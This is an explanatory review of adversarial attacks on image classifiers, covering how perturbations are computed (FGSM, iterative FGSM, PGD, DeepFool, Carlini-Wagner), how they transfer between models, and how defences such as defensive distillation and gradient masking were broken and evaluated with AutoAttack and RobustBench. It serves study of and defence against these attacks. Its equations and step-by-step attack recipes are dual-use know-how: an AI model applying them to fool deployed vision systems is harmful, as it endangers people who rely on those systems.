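# Adversarial attacks on image classifiers: loss gradients, feature disruption and transfer between models

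## What is an adversarial perturbation, and how was it discovered?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the pixels of an image that makes an image classifier give a wrong label, although a person comparing the original and altered images sees the same picture. The altered image is called an adversarial example. Most image classifiers are neural networks, programs that learn to sort pictures into classes by adjusting millions of numerical weights on labelled examples. Their accuracy on ordinary photographs is a poor guide to how they behave on photographs that someone has deliberately altered.

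The study of adversarial perturbations in deep networks dates from December 2013, when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* how to compute them. They also found that a perturbation made for one network sometimes fooled another that they had trained separately. This effect, called transfer, makes adversarial perturbations a security problem, because an attacker without access to a system's internals may still be able to fool it with perturbations made for a similar system.

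### From pixels to a label

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has three values per pixel (red, green and blue), or 150,528 numbers in total, usually rescaled to between 0 and 1. The network passes them through a sequence of layers. A typical layer multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The layer's outputs are called activations. In a convolutional network, the type used in most early work on adversarial examples, a layer slides many small filters across the image, and each filter produces a grid of activations. The stack of these grids is called the layer's feature map.

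The last layer produces one score for each class, the logit. A function called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The label is simply the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit.

Training requires a measure of how wrong the network is on an image, usually the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct class. The loss is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and 4.6 when p is 0.01. The training program computes the gradient of this loss with respect to the weights, which is the rate at which the loss changes as each weight increases. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats both steps many thousands of times.

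An attacker can use the same method to change the image instead of the weights. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which measures how fast the loss would rise if each of the 150,528 values went up. Moving the pixels along this gradient makes the correct label less probable. The computation takes little compute because a single backward pass through the network yields all 150,528 rates. But the gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the current image, so it may not predict the effect of a large step.

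### Measuring the size of a perturbation

Researchers use a norm to express the size of a perturbation r as a single number. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of r, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value.

Two perturbations can rank in opposite order under the L∞ and L2 norms. Shifting all 150,528 values by one brightness level out of 255, which nobody would notice, gives an L∞ norm of 0.004 and an L2 norm of about 1.5. Turning the red value of a single black pixel fully on gives 1 under both norms, so the L2 norm is smaller for the red dot even though the dot is visible.

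Most later attacks on image classifiers limit the L∞ norm of the perturbation. Authors call this limit ε (epsilon) and usually write it as a fraction of 255, because ordinary image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. With ε = 16/255, any value may move by up to 16 levels in either direction, about 6% of the full range. No norm measures what people actually see, so the limit is a convention about visibility, and a change within it may still be visible.

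### What the attacker knows and wants

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the target model, including its weights, and computes the gradient on it directly. Few real attackers have this access. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, says in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test against the worst case.

Black-box attacks work without that access. Some send the model altered images and use the returned scores or labels to choose the next alteration. A pure transfer attack sends no trial images. The attacker computes the perturbation on a surrogate model, to which they have full access, and then submits the finished image to the target model. The attack succeeds if the target model misclassifies that image, even though the attacker tuned it to a different network.

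Attacks also differ in their aim. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives a particular wrong label chosen by the attacker, such as "ostrich", which is much harder to achieve on a model the attacker has never examined. (The "target model" is the model under attack, whether or not the attack is targeted.) The attack success rate is the share of attacked images on which the attack succeeds.

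### Evasion in 2013

People had been evading learned classifiers for some time before anyone tried it on deep networks. NIST traces the idea to a 1988 paper by Kearns and Li, and to two groups who showed in 2004 how to defeat the linear classifiers in spam filters. A spammer who knows which words a filter treats as evidence of legitimate mail can add those words to a message.

Christian Szegedy, who came to the subject from image recognition, dates his discovery of adversarial examples to 2011 in *Christian Szegedy*, an interview on the website of the data company Scale AI. He says he left the examples unpublished for almost two years because he was "too lazy to publish it". According to Popular Science's *Fooling the machine*, the Google team delayed publication to make sure that the effect was real and not an anomaly. Szegedy says that Wojciech Zaremba proposed a joint paper collecting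 several oddities of neural networks, but other contributors dropped out and adversarial examples became most of the paper. Its first half, which remains from the original plan, tests whether individual units in the upper layers carry more meaning than random combinations of them, and reports no difference. A decade later ICLR (2024), a leading machine-learning conference, made the paper runner-up for its first Test of Time award and credited it with helping to start research on both attacks and defences.

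Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, arrived at a closely related method in the same year, independently and from the side of computer security. They considered classifiers with two classes, legitimate and malicious. Such a classifier computes a single score g(x) and accepts the input as legitimate if the score is below zero. The attacker starts from a malicious sample x₀ and solves

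minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ d_max

where d is a distance and d_max the attacker's budget. The procedure takes a small step down the gradient of g, pulls the sample back to the edge of the permitted region if it has strayed outside, and stops when further steps no longer help. Barely crossing the boundary would be enough to evade detection. But a defender could undo such an attack by shifting the threshold slightly, so Biggio's group had the attacker push the score as low as the budget allows.

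Biggio's group demonstrated the attack on images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each 28 × 28 pixels in shades of grey. They trained a linear classifier on 100 samples to tell "3" from "7" and attacked a correctly classified "3". The attack could change the image by at most 5,000 grey levels in total, or about six per pixel if spread evenly. The attacked image looked only faintly like a "7", but the classifier reliably labelled it as one. They also tried adding a term to the objective, which they called mimicry, that favours resemblance to known samples of the other class. With this term, the image became a visible blend of both digits.

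The more practical test was detecting malicious PDF files from their keyword counts. An attacker can easily add keywords to a PDF but can't safely remove any, so the attack was only allowed to add them. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to get past a linear classifier. Neural networks looked much safer, but mostly because the attack's search stalled early. Their score was nearly flat over large regions, so the gradient there was close to zero. Mimicry gave the search a direction again, and the networks failed much more often.

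Biggio's group also tried the attack without access to the classifier. They trained a surrogate on only 100 files, a fifth as many as the target classifier was trained on, using labels the target assigned. Attacks computed on the surrogate succeeded only slightly less often than attacks with full knowledge. But the experiment assumed that the attacker knew the type of classifier and the features it used, so the surrogate closely resembled the target. The experiment doesn't show whether a perturbation would carry over between networks of different design or with no training images in common.

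### Searching for the smallest perturbation

Szegedy's group posed the problem the other way round. Biggio's attacker has a fixed budget and looks for the most confident mistake within it. Szegedy's attacker chooses a wrong label l and looks for the smallest change that produces it:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

Here x is the original image, m is the number of pixel values and f is the classifier, which returns a label. The second condition keeps every pixel value in the valid range, so the result is still an image.

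Solving this exactly is hard, partly because a label jumps from one class to another and offers no slope to follow. So Szegedy's group replaced the strict condition on the label with a penalty. In the clearer restatement by Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, the easier problem reads

minimise c · ‖r‖₂² + loss(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

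The loss is small when the network gives the chosen label l a high probability. The constant c controls how strongly the optimization penalizes changes to the image. If c is very large, the best solution barely changes the image, and the network still labels it correctly. A very small c lets the label change but makes the perturbation larger than necessary.

The attack runs as follows. Choose a value of c. Minimise the expression with box-constrained L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method that uses the last few gradients to estimate how the function curves, and that here also keeps each pixel between 0 and 1. Check whether the network now gives the label l. Then adjust c and run the minimisation again, until it reaches the value at which the attack still works with the least distortion. (Szegedy's own text describes a search for the smallest c that works. Taken literally that would favour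 large perturbations, and Carlini and Wagner's version, in which the search looks for the c with the smallest resulting distance, is presumably what everyone meant.)

This procedure would find the smallest perturbation if the loss were convex, meaning shaped like a single bowl. A neural network's loss is not convex, so the search may miss a smaller perturbation, and its result is only an upper bound on the minimum size. The method is also slow because each image takes many rounds of optimisation. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) noted that this made training on adversarial examples impractical, and they replaced the search with a single step, the fast gradient sign method.

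### Ostriches

The best-known demonstration used AlexNet, the convolutional network that had won the ImageNet competition in 2012. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and its competition version has 1,000 classes. Szegedy's group took photographs that AlexNet classified correctly, including a school bus and a building, and computed perturbations that made it label all of them "ostrich, Struthio camelus". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two brightness levels out of 255. The group had to magnify the perturbations tenfold to make them visible in print. They chose the printed examples at random.

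Szegedy and colleagues reported that for every network they studied, not just AlexNet, and every image they tried, they found an adversarial example that was hard to tell from the original. One of these networks had about a billion weights and had learned from unlabeled YouTube images, and they had added a simple car detector to it.

Random noise is far less harmful than an adversarial perturbation. On MNIST, noise with a standard deviation of 1, equal to the whole range from black to white, left digits that a person could hardly read, yet the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial perturbations with about a sixteenth of that standard deviation reduced accuracy on the same kind of images to zero. The effect of a perturbation therefore depends strongly on its direction, and harmful directions must be rare enough that random sampling almost never finds one.

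"Intriguing properties of neural networks" tentatively explains how a network can have adversarial examples and still classify ordinary test images accurately. Adversarial examples might be extremely improbable, and so never appear in a test set, yet lie close to practically every image, much as rational numbers lie close to every real number. The paper states that their frequency is unknown. Its results count against depth as the cause of the weakness. On MNIST, the average distortion needed to make a model misclassify every image was 0.062 for a linear classifier and 0.058 for a network with two hidden layers.

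### The first measurements of transfer

The MNIST experiments matter more for transfer than the images misclassified as ostriches. Distortion in these experiments is the square root of the average squared pixel change, which equals the L2 norm of the change divided by the square root of the number of pixels.

Szegedy's group first made adversarial examples for each of six classifiers and tested them on the others. The classifiers differed in design and in regularisation, the penalty that keeps weights small during training. Perturbations made for a lightly regularised linear classifier, with an average distortion of 0.062, fooled the two networks with hidden layers only 2% and 3.9% of the time. Perturbations made for a very heavily regularised linear classifier fooled the same networks 48.1% and 47% of the time, but their average distortion was 0.14, more than twice as large. These results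 alone don't show whether the heavily regularised classifier was a better surrogate or whether its perturbations transferred more often only because it took larger ones to fool it.

A further experiment separated the two possibilities. The group split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves. On the first half they trained network A, with two hidden layers of 100 units each, and network B, with hidden layers of 123 and 456 units. On the second half they trained A′, which had the same design as A. They tested the networks on test images altered by the smallest perturbations they could find, then tested them again with those perturbations scaled up to a standard deviation of 0.1. The table shows the share of images each network got wrong.

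| Perturbation | Size | Errors of A | Errors of B | Errors of A′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made for A | 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Made for B | 0.059 | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| Made for A′ | 0.058 | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| Random noise | 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Made for A, amplified | 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Made for B, amplified | 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| Made for A′, amplified | 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
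| Random noise | 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

Perturbations just large enough to fool A rarely fooled its twin, A′. A′ misclassified 5.9% of the perturbed images, compared with 2.1% of clean test images and 2.4% of noisy ones, so the attack added only about 3.5 percentage points to the error from noise. When the same perturbations were scaled up to 0.1, A′ misclassified 43% of the images, while its error on equally strong noise stayed below 3%. Scaling changed only the length of the perturbations, so their direction must have been harmful to both networks from the start.

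The smallest perturbation is a poor candidate for transfer because the search for it stops as soon as the image crosses the boundary between two classes in one particular network. A second network's boundary may be slightly further away, in which case that network still assigns the image to its original class. An attacker who wants to fool unknown models should therefore move the image further past the boundary. Later researchers do this by fixing a size limit in advance and increasing the model's error as much as possible within it, as Biggio's group had done.

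In the table, amplified perturbations made for A fooled B 98% of the time but A′ only 43% of the time, even though A′, unlike B, has the same design as A. In this test, sharing training data helped transfer more than sharing a design. This is limited evidence, because all three networks were small, none was convolutional, and the images were of handwritten digits. Szegedy's group had only preliminary observations of AlexNet to suggest that convolutional networks behave similarly.

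They also tried to improve a network by mixing a changing pool of adversarial examples into its training data throughout training, an early form of what others later named adversarial training. A small MNIST network trained this way made errors on less than 1.2% of the test images, against 1.6% with ordinary regularisation and about 1.3% with dropout, a method that switches off random units during training. The gain appeared only when they perturbed the outputs of each layer and trained the layers above on the result, and perturbations of the higher layers seemed the most useful. The result was preliminary, but it was an early sign that perturbing a network's internal layers can have a large effect.

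### What the layer-by-layer bounds explain

How can a change of less than two brightness levels overturn the output of a whole network? Szegedy's group looked for an answer in the Lipschitz constant, which limits how much a function can amplify a change in its input. Layer k has the constant L_k if, for any input x and any change r,

‖φ_k(x + r) − φ_k(x)‖ ≤ L_k · ‖r‖

where φ_k is the computation that the layer performs. The output of each layer is the input of the next, so the possible amplifications multiply. A change of size ‖r‖ in the image can alter the final output by at most L₁ × L₂ × … × L_K times ‖r‖, for a network of K layers.

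A layer that multiplies by a weight matrix and sets negative results to zero can magnify a change in its input by at most the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. "Intriguing properties of neural networks" reports this bound for each layer of AlexNet: 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers, and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three fully connected layers. Each bound is small on its own, but their product is nearly 800,000.

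That number is an upper bound on how much the network could amplify a perturbation. The amplification on real images may never come near it, because a perturbation would have to line up with the most sensitive direction of every layer in turn. A small bound would prove that no small perturbation can do much harm but, as the authors stressed, a large bound does not establish whether harmful ones exist. They suggested penalising large bounds during training as a possible remedy.

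The bounds also don't explain transfer, and Szegedy and colleagues said their analysis was not meant to explain why the same examples fool networks with other settings or other training data. The bounds are calculated from the weights of one network. Two networks could both have huge bounds but be fragile in unrelated directions, and a perturbation made for the first would then affect the second about as much as random noise. In the experiment with the twin networks, the perturbations had more effect than random noise, and the paper has no theory for why.

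### A common test for later attacks

By the 2020s researchers had published more than a hundred methods for making perturbations transfer, and had tested most of them under conditions they chose themselves. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reran these methods under a single protocol, and their benchmark is the closest the field has to a common standard for comparing them.

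It uses 1,000 ImageNet-type images, reduced to 224 × 224 pixels. The surrogate is ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, unless a method requires something else. Perturbations are limited to ε = 16/255 in the L∞ norm. Untargeted attacks run for ten steps of 1.6/255 each, and targeted attacks run for 300 steps. An attack that changes every pixel by the full limit produces a distortion of about 0.063, nearly ten times the average for the AlexNet images misclassified as ostriches. Success rates under these rules are therefore little guide to how well a barely perceptible change would transfer.

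The benchmark tests each attack on eight models with standard training. Four are convolutional: ResNet-50 itself, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3. The other four (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin) are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and combine information across them. The benchmark also includes five defences. One is an adversarially trained model, and another is randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of the image and returns the most common answer. The other three, HGD, NRP and DiffPure, are meant to remove the perturbation before the image reaches a classifier.

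For untargeted attacks, the success rate is the share of attacked images that the model labels incorrectly. This includes images it would have mislabeled without the attack. Many of the successes against the adversarially trained model seem to be errors of this kind, which probably explains why the rate against it stays between 39.7% and 49.7% across all the gradient-based attacks in the benchmark, while the rate against VGG-16 ranges from 36.5% to 95.3%.

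Wang and colleagues' averages can hide differences in how well attacks transfer, because they cover all 13 columns, and one of these is usually the surrogate, on which the attack is white-box. The fast gradient sign method averages 30.3% and its ten-step version 27.7%, but the ten-step version fools the surrogate 99.6% of the time and the one-step version only 49.2%. Without the surrogate, the averages are 28.7% for the one-step version and 21.7% for the ten-step version.

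## How do attacks use the gradient of the loss?

The simplest attack that uses the gradient of the loss is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Later attacks repeat its single step many times, or follow the gradient of another function of the network's output.

### Why the sign of the gradient is the best single step

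Write J(x) for the loss on an image x with its correct label, and g for the gradient of that loss with respect to the n pixel values. For a small perturbation η,

J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ

The attacker wants the sum on the right to be as large as possible, but no pixel value may change by more than ε. This limit applies to each value separately, so the attacker can choose each term without regard to the others. The term gᵢηᵢ is largest when ηᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and the full size ε. The best perturbation is therefore

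η = ε · sign(g)

and it raises the approximate loss by ε · (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|). Pixels with a tiny gradient move just as far as pixels with a large one, because under an L∞ limit a change to one pixel leaves the budget of the others untouched. Under an L2 limit all pixels share one budget, and the best step is proportional to g itself.

The attack takes one forward and one backward pass. On MNIST, with ε = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, it made a simple linear classifier misclassify 99.9% of the digits. A small neural network got 89.4% of the attacked digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. An ε of 0.25 is large, but people can still read the attacked digits because MNIST images are almost pure black and white. On ImageNet, Goodfellow and colleagues used an ε of only 0.007 to change the label that GoogLeNet, a large convolutional network, gave to a photograph.

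### The linearity argument

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because deep networks are too close to linear, not because they are extremely nonlinear, as researchers had suspected. If a score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, w · x, then a perturbation η changes it by w · η. Suppose the attacker can change each pixel value by at most ε and sets η = ε · sign(w). The change to every pixel then raises the score or leaves it the same, and the total change is εmn, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixel values. The total change therefore grows in proportion to n, even though ε stays the same for larger images.

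Suppose a linear score has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 inputs and every weight is either 0.001 or −0.001. Changing each input by 16/255 in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by

150,528 × 0.001 × 16/255 ≈ 9.4

If the attacker picks the signs at random, the contributions mostly cancel. The shift in the score then has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of √150,528 × 0.001 × 16/255, or about 0.02. The aligned perturbation is no larger than the noise at any pixel, but it shifts the score almost 400 times as far as the noise typically does. If the score is the logit of a two-class classifier that gives the correct class a probability of 99%, the aligned perturbation cuts that probability to below 1%, while the noise leaves it at about 99%.

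Real networks aren't linear, but their designers choose components that behave almost linearly because such networks are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues' main evidence that this makes networks vulnerable was the success of FGSM, which relies on a linear approximation. Networks they trained on images with random noise of size ε still got 86% to 90% of FGSM examples wrong, while training on FGSM examples cut the error to 17.9%. They also used linearity to explain transfer, which is a separate claim.

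Later measurements give mixed support to the linear explanation. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner followed the straight line from an image to its adversarial example and found that the logit of the wrong class rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its FGSM example usually lie on different linear pieces of the network, and that the FGSM direction crosses more pieces than a random direction does. The paper concluded that this falsifies the linear explanation. The finding rules out the strict version, in which the whole step stays on one piece, but the argument about many small contributions still holds as long as the loss keeps rising from piece to piece.

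### Taking many small steps

Because a gradient is reliable only near the current image, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, split the step into many and recomputed the gradient after each one. Their attack, now usually called iterative FGSM, starts at x₀ = x and repeats

xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇J(xₖ)))

where ∇J(xₖ) is the gradient at the current image and α is the step size. The clip operation pulls any pixel value that has moved more than ε from its original back to the limit, and keeps every value between 0 and 255. Kurakin and colleagues used α = 1 brightness level and took the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε steps. For ε = 16 that means 20 steps, and about 20 times the cost of FGSM.

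In a test on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, FGSM halved the Inception v3 network's accuracy even at ε = 2. Accuracy then stayed roughly level up to ε = 32 and approached zero only at 128, where people can't recognise the pictures either. A single gradient is evidently a poor guide to such a large step. The iterative attack lowered accuracy more than FGSM at every ε below 48.

Many of the errors that untargeted attacks caused on ImageNet were minor, such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. So Kurakin and colleagues also ran a targeted version, which changes the image in steps that lower the loss for the class the network considers least likely. This version made the network misclassify most images even at fairly small ε, and the errors were larger, such as mistaking a dog for an aeroplane.

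### Projected gradient descent with a random start

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula. Training should find the weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack, which looks for the perturbation δ with the highest loss. The outer minimum is adversarial training, which adjusts the weights to lower that worst-case loss. FGSM solves the inner problem crudely. Mądry's group used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes the same steps as iterative FGSM but begins at a random point within the permitted range. (The name says "descent" although the attack climbs the loss; it descends the negative loss.)

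The random start is partly a check, because the loss has many local maxima and PGD might reach a poor one from any single starting point. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images. The end points were far apart, at angles close to 90° to one another as seen from the original image, but their losses were nearly equal. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. They were extrapolating from a few networks on small images, and later work found networks on which PGD with the usual loss fails badly.

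Their trained networks became the reference point for defences. The MNIST network classified 98.8% of clean images correctly, and 89.3% when attacked at ε = 0.3 by PGD with 100 steps and 20 random restarts. CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, was harder. At ε = 8/255, the network's accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM but 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD, so testing with FGSM alone would have overstated its robustness by about ten percentage points. Robust training also lowered its accuracy on clean images to 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for a network with ordinary training.

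Training on FGSM examples at large ε worked much worse. The networks learned to handle the narrow set of perturbations that FGSM produces and had no robustness to PGD. Mądry's group also found that as perturbations grew, the harmful ones aligned less and less with the gradient at the original image, and some pointed against it. The linear approximation of the loss is therefore most useful for small perturbations.

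### DeepFool

FGSM and PGD fix the size of the perturbation and raise the loss as far as they can. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, instead looked for the smallest perturbation, in the L2 norm, that changes the label to anything else. They started from a case with an exact answer. A linear classifier with two classes computes f(x) = w · x + b and chooses the class by the sign of f. The shortest route to the boundary, where f = 0, runs at a right angle to it:

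r = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖₂²

DeepFool uses the gradient of a network's output to approximate the network as linear around the current image. It takes the shortest step to the boundary of that approximation and repeats until the label changes. With more than two classes, it estimates the distance to each rival class by dividing the gap between the rival's score and the original class's score by the length of that gap's gradient, then steps towards the nearest rival. At the end, it lengthens the whole perturbation by 2% so that the image lands just past the boundary.

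DeepFool usually needed fewer than three rounds, though each round requires a gradient for every class it considers. On GoogLeNet, its average perturbation was 0.19% of the image's L2 norm, compared with 4.7% for FGSM. DeepFool took 800 milliseconds to compute a perturbation, while FGSM took 80. On one CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image and the L-BFGS search took more than 50 seconds to find perturbations of about the same size.

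The comparison with FGSM overstates DeepFool's advantage, because FGSM is designed for the L∞ norm and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gave it a single ε for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them. When they measured both attacks in the L∞ norm, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, DeepFool's perturbations were only about two to three times smaller.

### The Carlini-Wagner attack

DeepFool is greedy, and nothing guarantees that its result is the smallest possible. Carlini and Wagner spent far more computation on each image and found smaller perturbations. On Inception v3 their untargeted perturbations had an average L2 norm of 0.32, against 0.91 for DeepFool. Their main attack is targeted. For a chosen label t it solves

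minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

where

f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

and Z(x′) is the list of logits. The inner difference is a margin, the amount by which the best rival of t is ahead. With κ = 0, f drops to zero as soon as t has the highest logit, and from then on the attack only shrinks the perturbation. A positive κ demands that t win by at least κ, which produces an adversarial example that the network misclassifies with high confidence.

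The attack must also keep the pixels between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner wrote each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies in that range, and optimised w without limits on its value. To find a good c in their tests, they tried 20 values per image with 10,000 gradient steps each, although about 1,000 were usually enough. Finally, they rounded every pixel to a whole brightness level and checked that the attack still worked, a step that most earlier authors had skipped.

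The choice of objective mattered more than the choice of optimiser. On MNIST, with randomly chosen target labels, the margin between logits always produced an adversarial example, while the same margin computed from probabilities succeeded only 44% of the time. Cross-entropy also always succeeded, but its perturbations were about a quarter larger than those from the logit margin. When a network is confident, its probabilities barely respond to small changes in the image. The gradient of the cross-entropy objective averaged about one millionth at the original image and one half near the adversarial example, so a value of c large enough to start the search is far too large for it to work well near the adversarial example.

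When the target label was chosen at random, Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack on Inception v3 succeeded on every image, with an average distortion of 0.96. Their L∞ attack also always succeeded, with a largest change of about 1.5 brightness levels. Iterative FGSM succeeded on 99% of images with somewhat larger changes, and one-step FGSM succeeded on only 2%. Carlini and Wagner's attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier attacks in these norms, but none took more than a few minutes per image.

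### How defensive distillation failed

The attack became famous for breaking defensive distillation, a defence that had reportedly cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. During training, the defence divides every logit by a temperature T, typically 100, before applying softmax. The defender trains one network this way, records the probabilities it gives to the training images, and trains a second network of the same design to reproduce them. The defender then uses the second network with T = 1.

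Because training divides the logits by 100, the second network learns logits roughly 100 times larger than usual. Carlini and Wagner measured an average total size of 482, against 5.8 for an ordinary network. With T back at 1, softmax turns such logits into a probability so close to 1 that 32-bit arithmetic rounds the gradient of the loss to zero. The older attacks then had no gradient to follow, although the adversarial examples still existed.

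Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, first showed this by scaling the logits back down before softmax. With this and two other small changes to an existing attack, they made the network give 96.4% of MNIST images the label they chose. Their margin attack doesn't need the rescaling, because it works on the logits directly. It succeeded on 100% of images against distilled MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, and on MNIST the temperature had no effect on how large a perturbation it needed. They judged that distillation added almost no value, which is slightly harsh for CIFAR-10, where the average distortion rose from 0.33 to 0.60.

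Carlini and Wagner broke the defence a second time without using its gradient. They attacked an ordinary MNIST network with κ = 40 and gave the resulting images to the distilled network, which misclassified practically all of them. They said they could not explain why scaling down the logits did not make FGSM work again.

### Gradient masking

Defensive distillation is an example of gradient masking, in which a defence removes the useful gradient but does not eliminate the adversarial examples. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at the ICLR conference that year and found that seven relied on gradient masking. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially, within the limits stated in each defence's paper.

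Some of the defences passed the image through a cleaning step that had no usable gradient. The cleaned image looks much like the original, so Athalye and colleagues applied the cleaning step when computing the prediction but treated it as if it did nothing when computing the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but accurate enough for an attack that takes many steps. Against defences that transform the image at random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. Where a defence repeated a computation so often that the gradient vanished or exploded, they rewrote the problem in terms of a different variable. Mądry's adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not depend on masking the gradient, and it kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack.

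Test results often reveal gradient masking. Signs include a one-step attack beating an iterative one, a black-box attack beating a white-box one, and random sampling finding adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss. Another sign is a success rate that does not rise with ε, or does not reach 100% when ε is unlimited. Athalye and colleagues warned that these signs may not catch every case, but other researchers began to treat them as a sufficient test. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected that defences which inject random noise can pass the checklist even when their apparent robustness comes from masking. Some current tools automate part of the check. The testing framework *Auto-ART* (2026), for example, screens a model for masking partly by comparing white-box with black-box results.

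Masking offers little protection against transfer attacks, because the attacker computes the gradient on a surrogate.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

By 2020, so many defences had failed that researchers' robustness figures for their own defences meant little. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) blamed in particular PGD's fixed step size and its use of cross-entropy. Their replacement, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as correctly classified only if all four fail.

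Two of the four are versions of PGD that choose their own step size. They begin with steps of 2ε. At set checkpoints they halve the step if fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the objective, or if the best value has stopped improving, and then continue from the best image so far. One version uses cross-entropy. The other aims at nine wrong labels in turn and uses a variant of this objective:

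−(z_y − maxᵢ≠ᵧ zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. The numerator is a margin much like Carlini and Wagner's. The denominator cancels any rescaling of the logits, so multiplying them all by 100, as distillation does in effect, doesn't change the loss. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses the model's scores on up to 5,000 randomly altered images and no gradients, so masking the gradient does not stop it.

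Croce and Hein tested 49 models whose output involves no randomness. For 48 of them, robust accuracy, the share of images a model still labels correctly under attack, was lower than the original papers had reported. For 13 models it was more than ten percentage points lower. Mądry's CIFAR-10 network lost only three points, from 47.04% to 44.04%. Another CIFAR-10 model, with a reported robust accuracy of 31.4%, scored 89.48% under the cross-entropy attack alone but zero under the margin-based attack.

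AutoAttack remains the usual white-box test. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the current standard tool. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) also reports results for FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack, but treats AutoAttack as the most reliable measure. To save computation, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used a reduced version of AutoAttack, with three attacks on a quarter of the test images, and got accuracies about half a point above the official ones.

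The official figures come from *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard that evaluates models with AutoAttack. Because a defence can be tuned to resist AutoAttack's four known attacks, RobustBench's organisers also invite outsiders to submit results from attacks designed for a particular model. An AutoAttack score is an upper bound on a model's true robustness, since a better attack might lower it.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed all 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, the 98 listed models average 53.44% robust accuracy. The top model, a very wide convolutional network, reaches 75.28%, compared with 44.04% for Mądry's. The top model labels 93.6% of clean images correctly, about six points fewer than the best model with ordinary training. On ImageNet, the 30 listed models average 46.69% under attack and 73.12% on clean images, with ε = 4/255,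 a quarter of the limit that the 2026 benchmark allows for transfer attacks.

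## Why do strong attacks on one model often fail on another, and how are they improved?

Repeating the gradient step makes an attack much stronger on the surrogate, the model used to compute the perturbations, but weaker on almost every other model. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, iterating FGSM roughly doubles its success rate on the ResNet-50 surrogate but lowers it from 54.6% to 36.5% on VGG-16. The rate also falls on the six other models with standard training, for example from 32.8% to 17.7% on Inception-v3 and from 11.9% to 7.5% on ViT.

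### Overfitting to the surrogate

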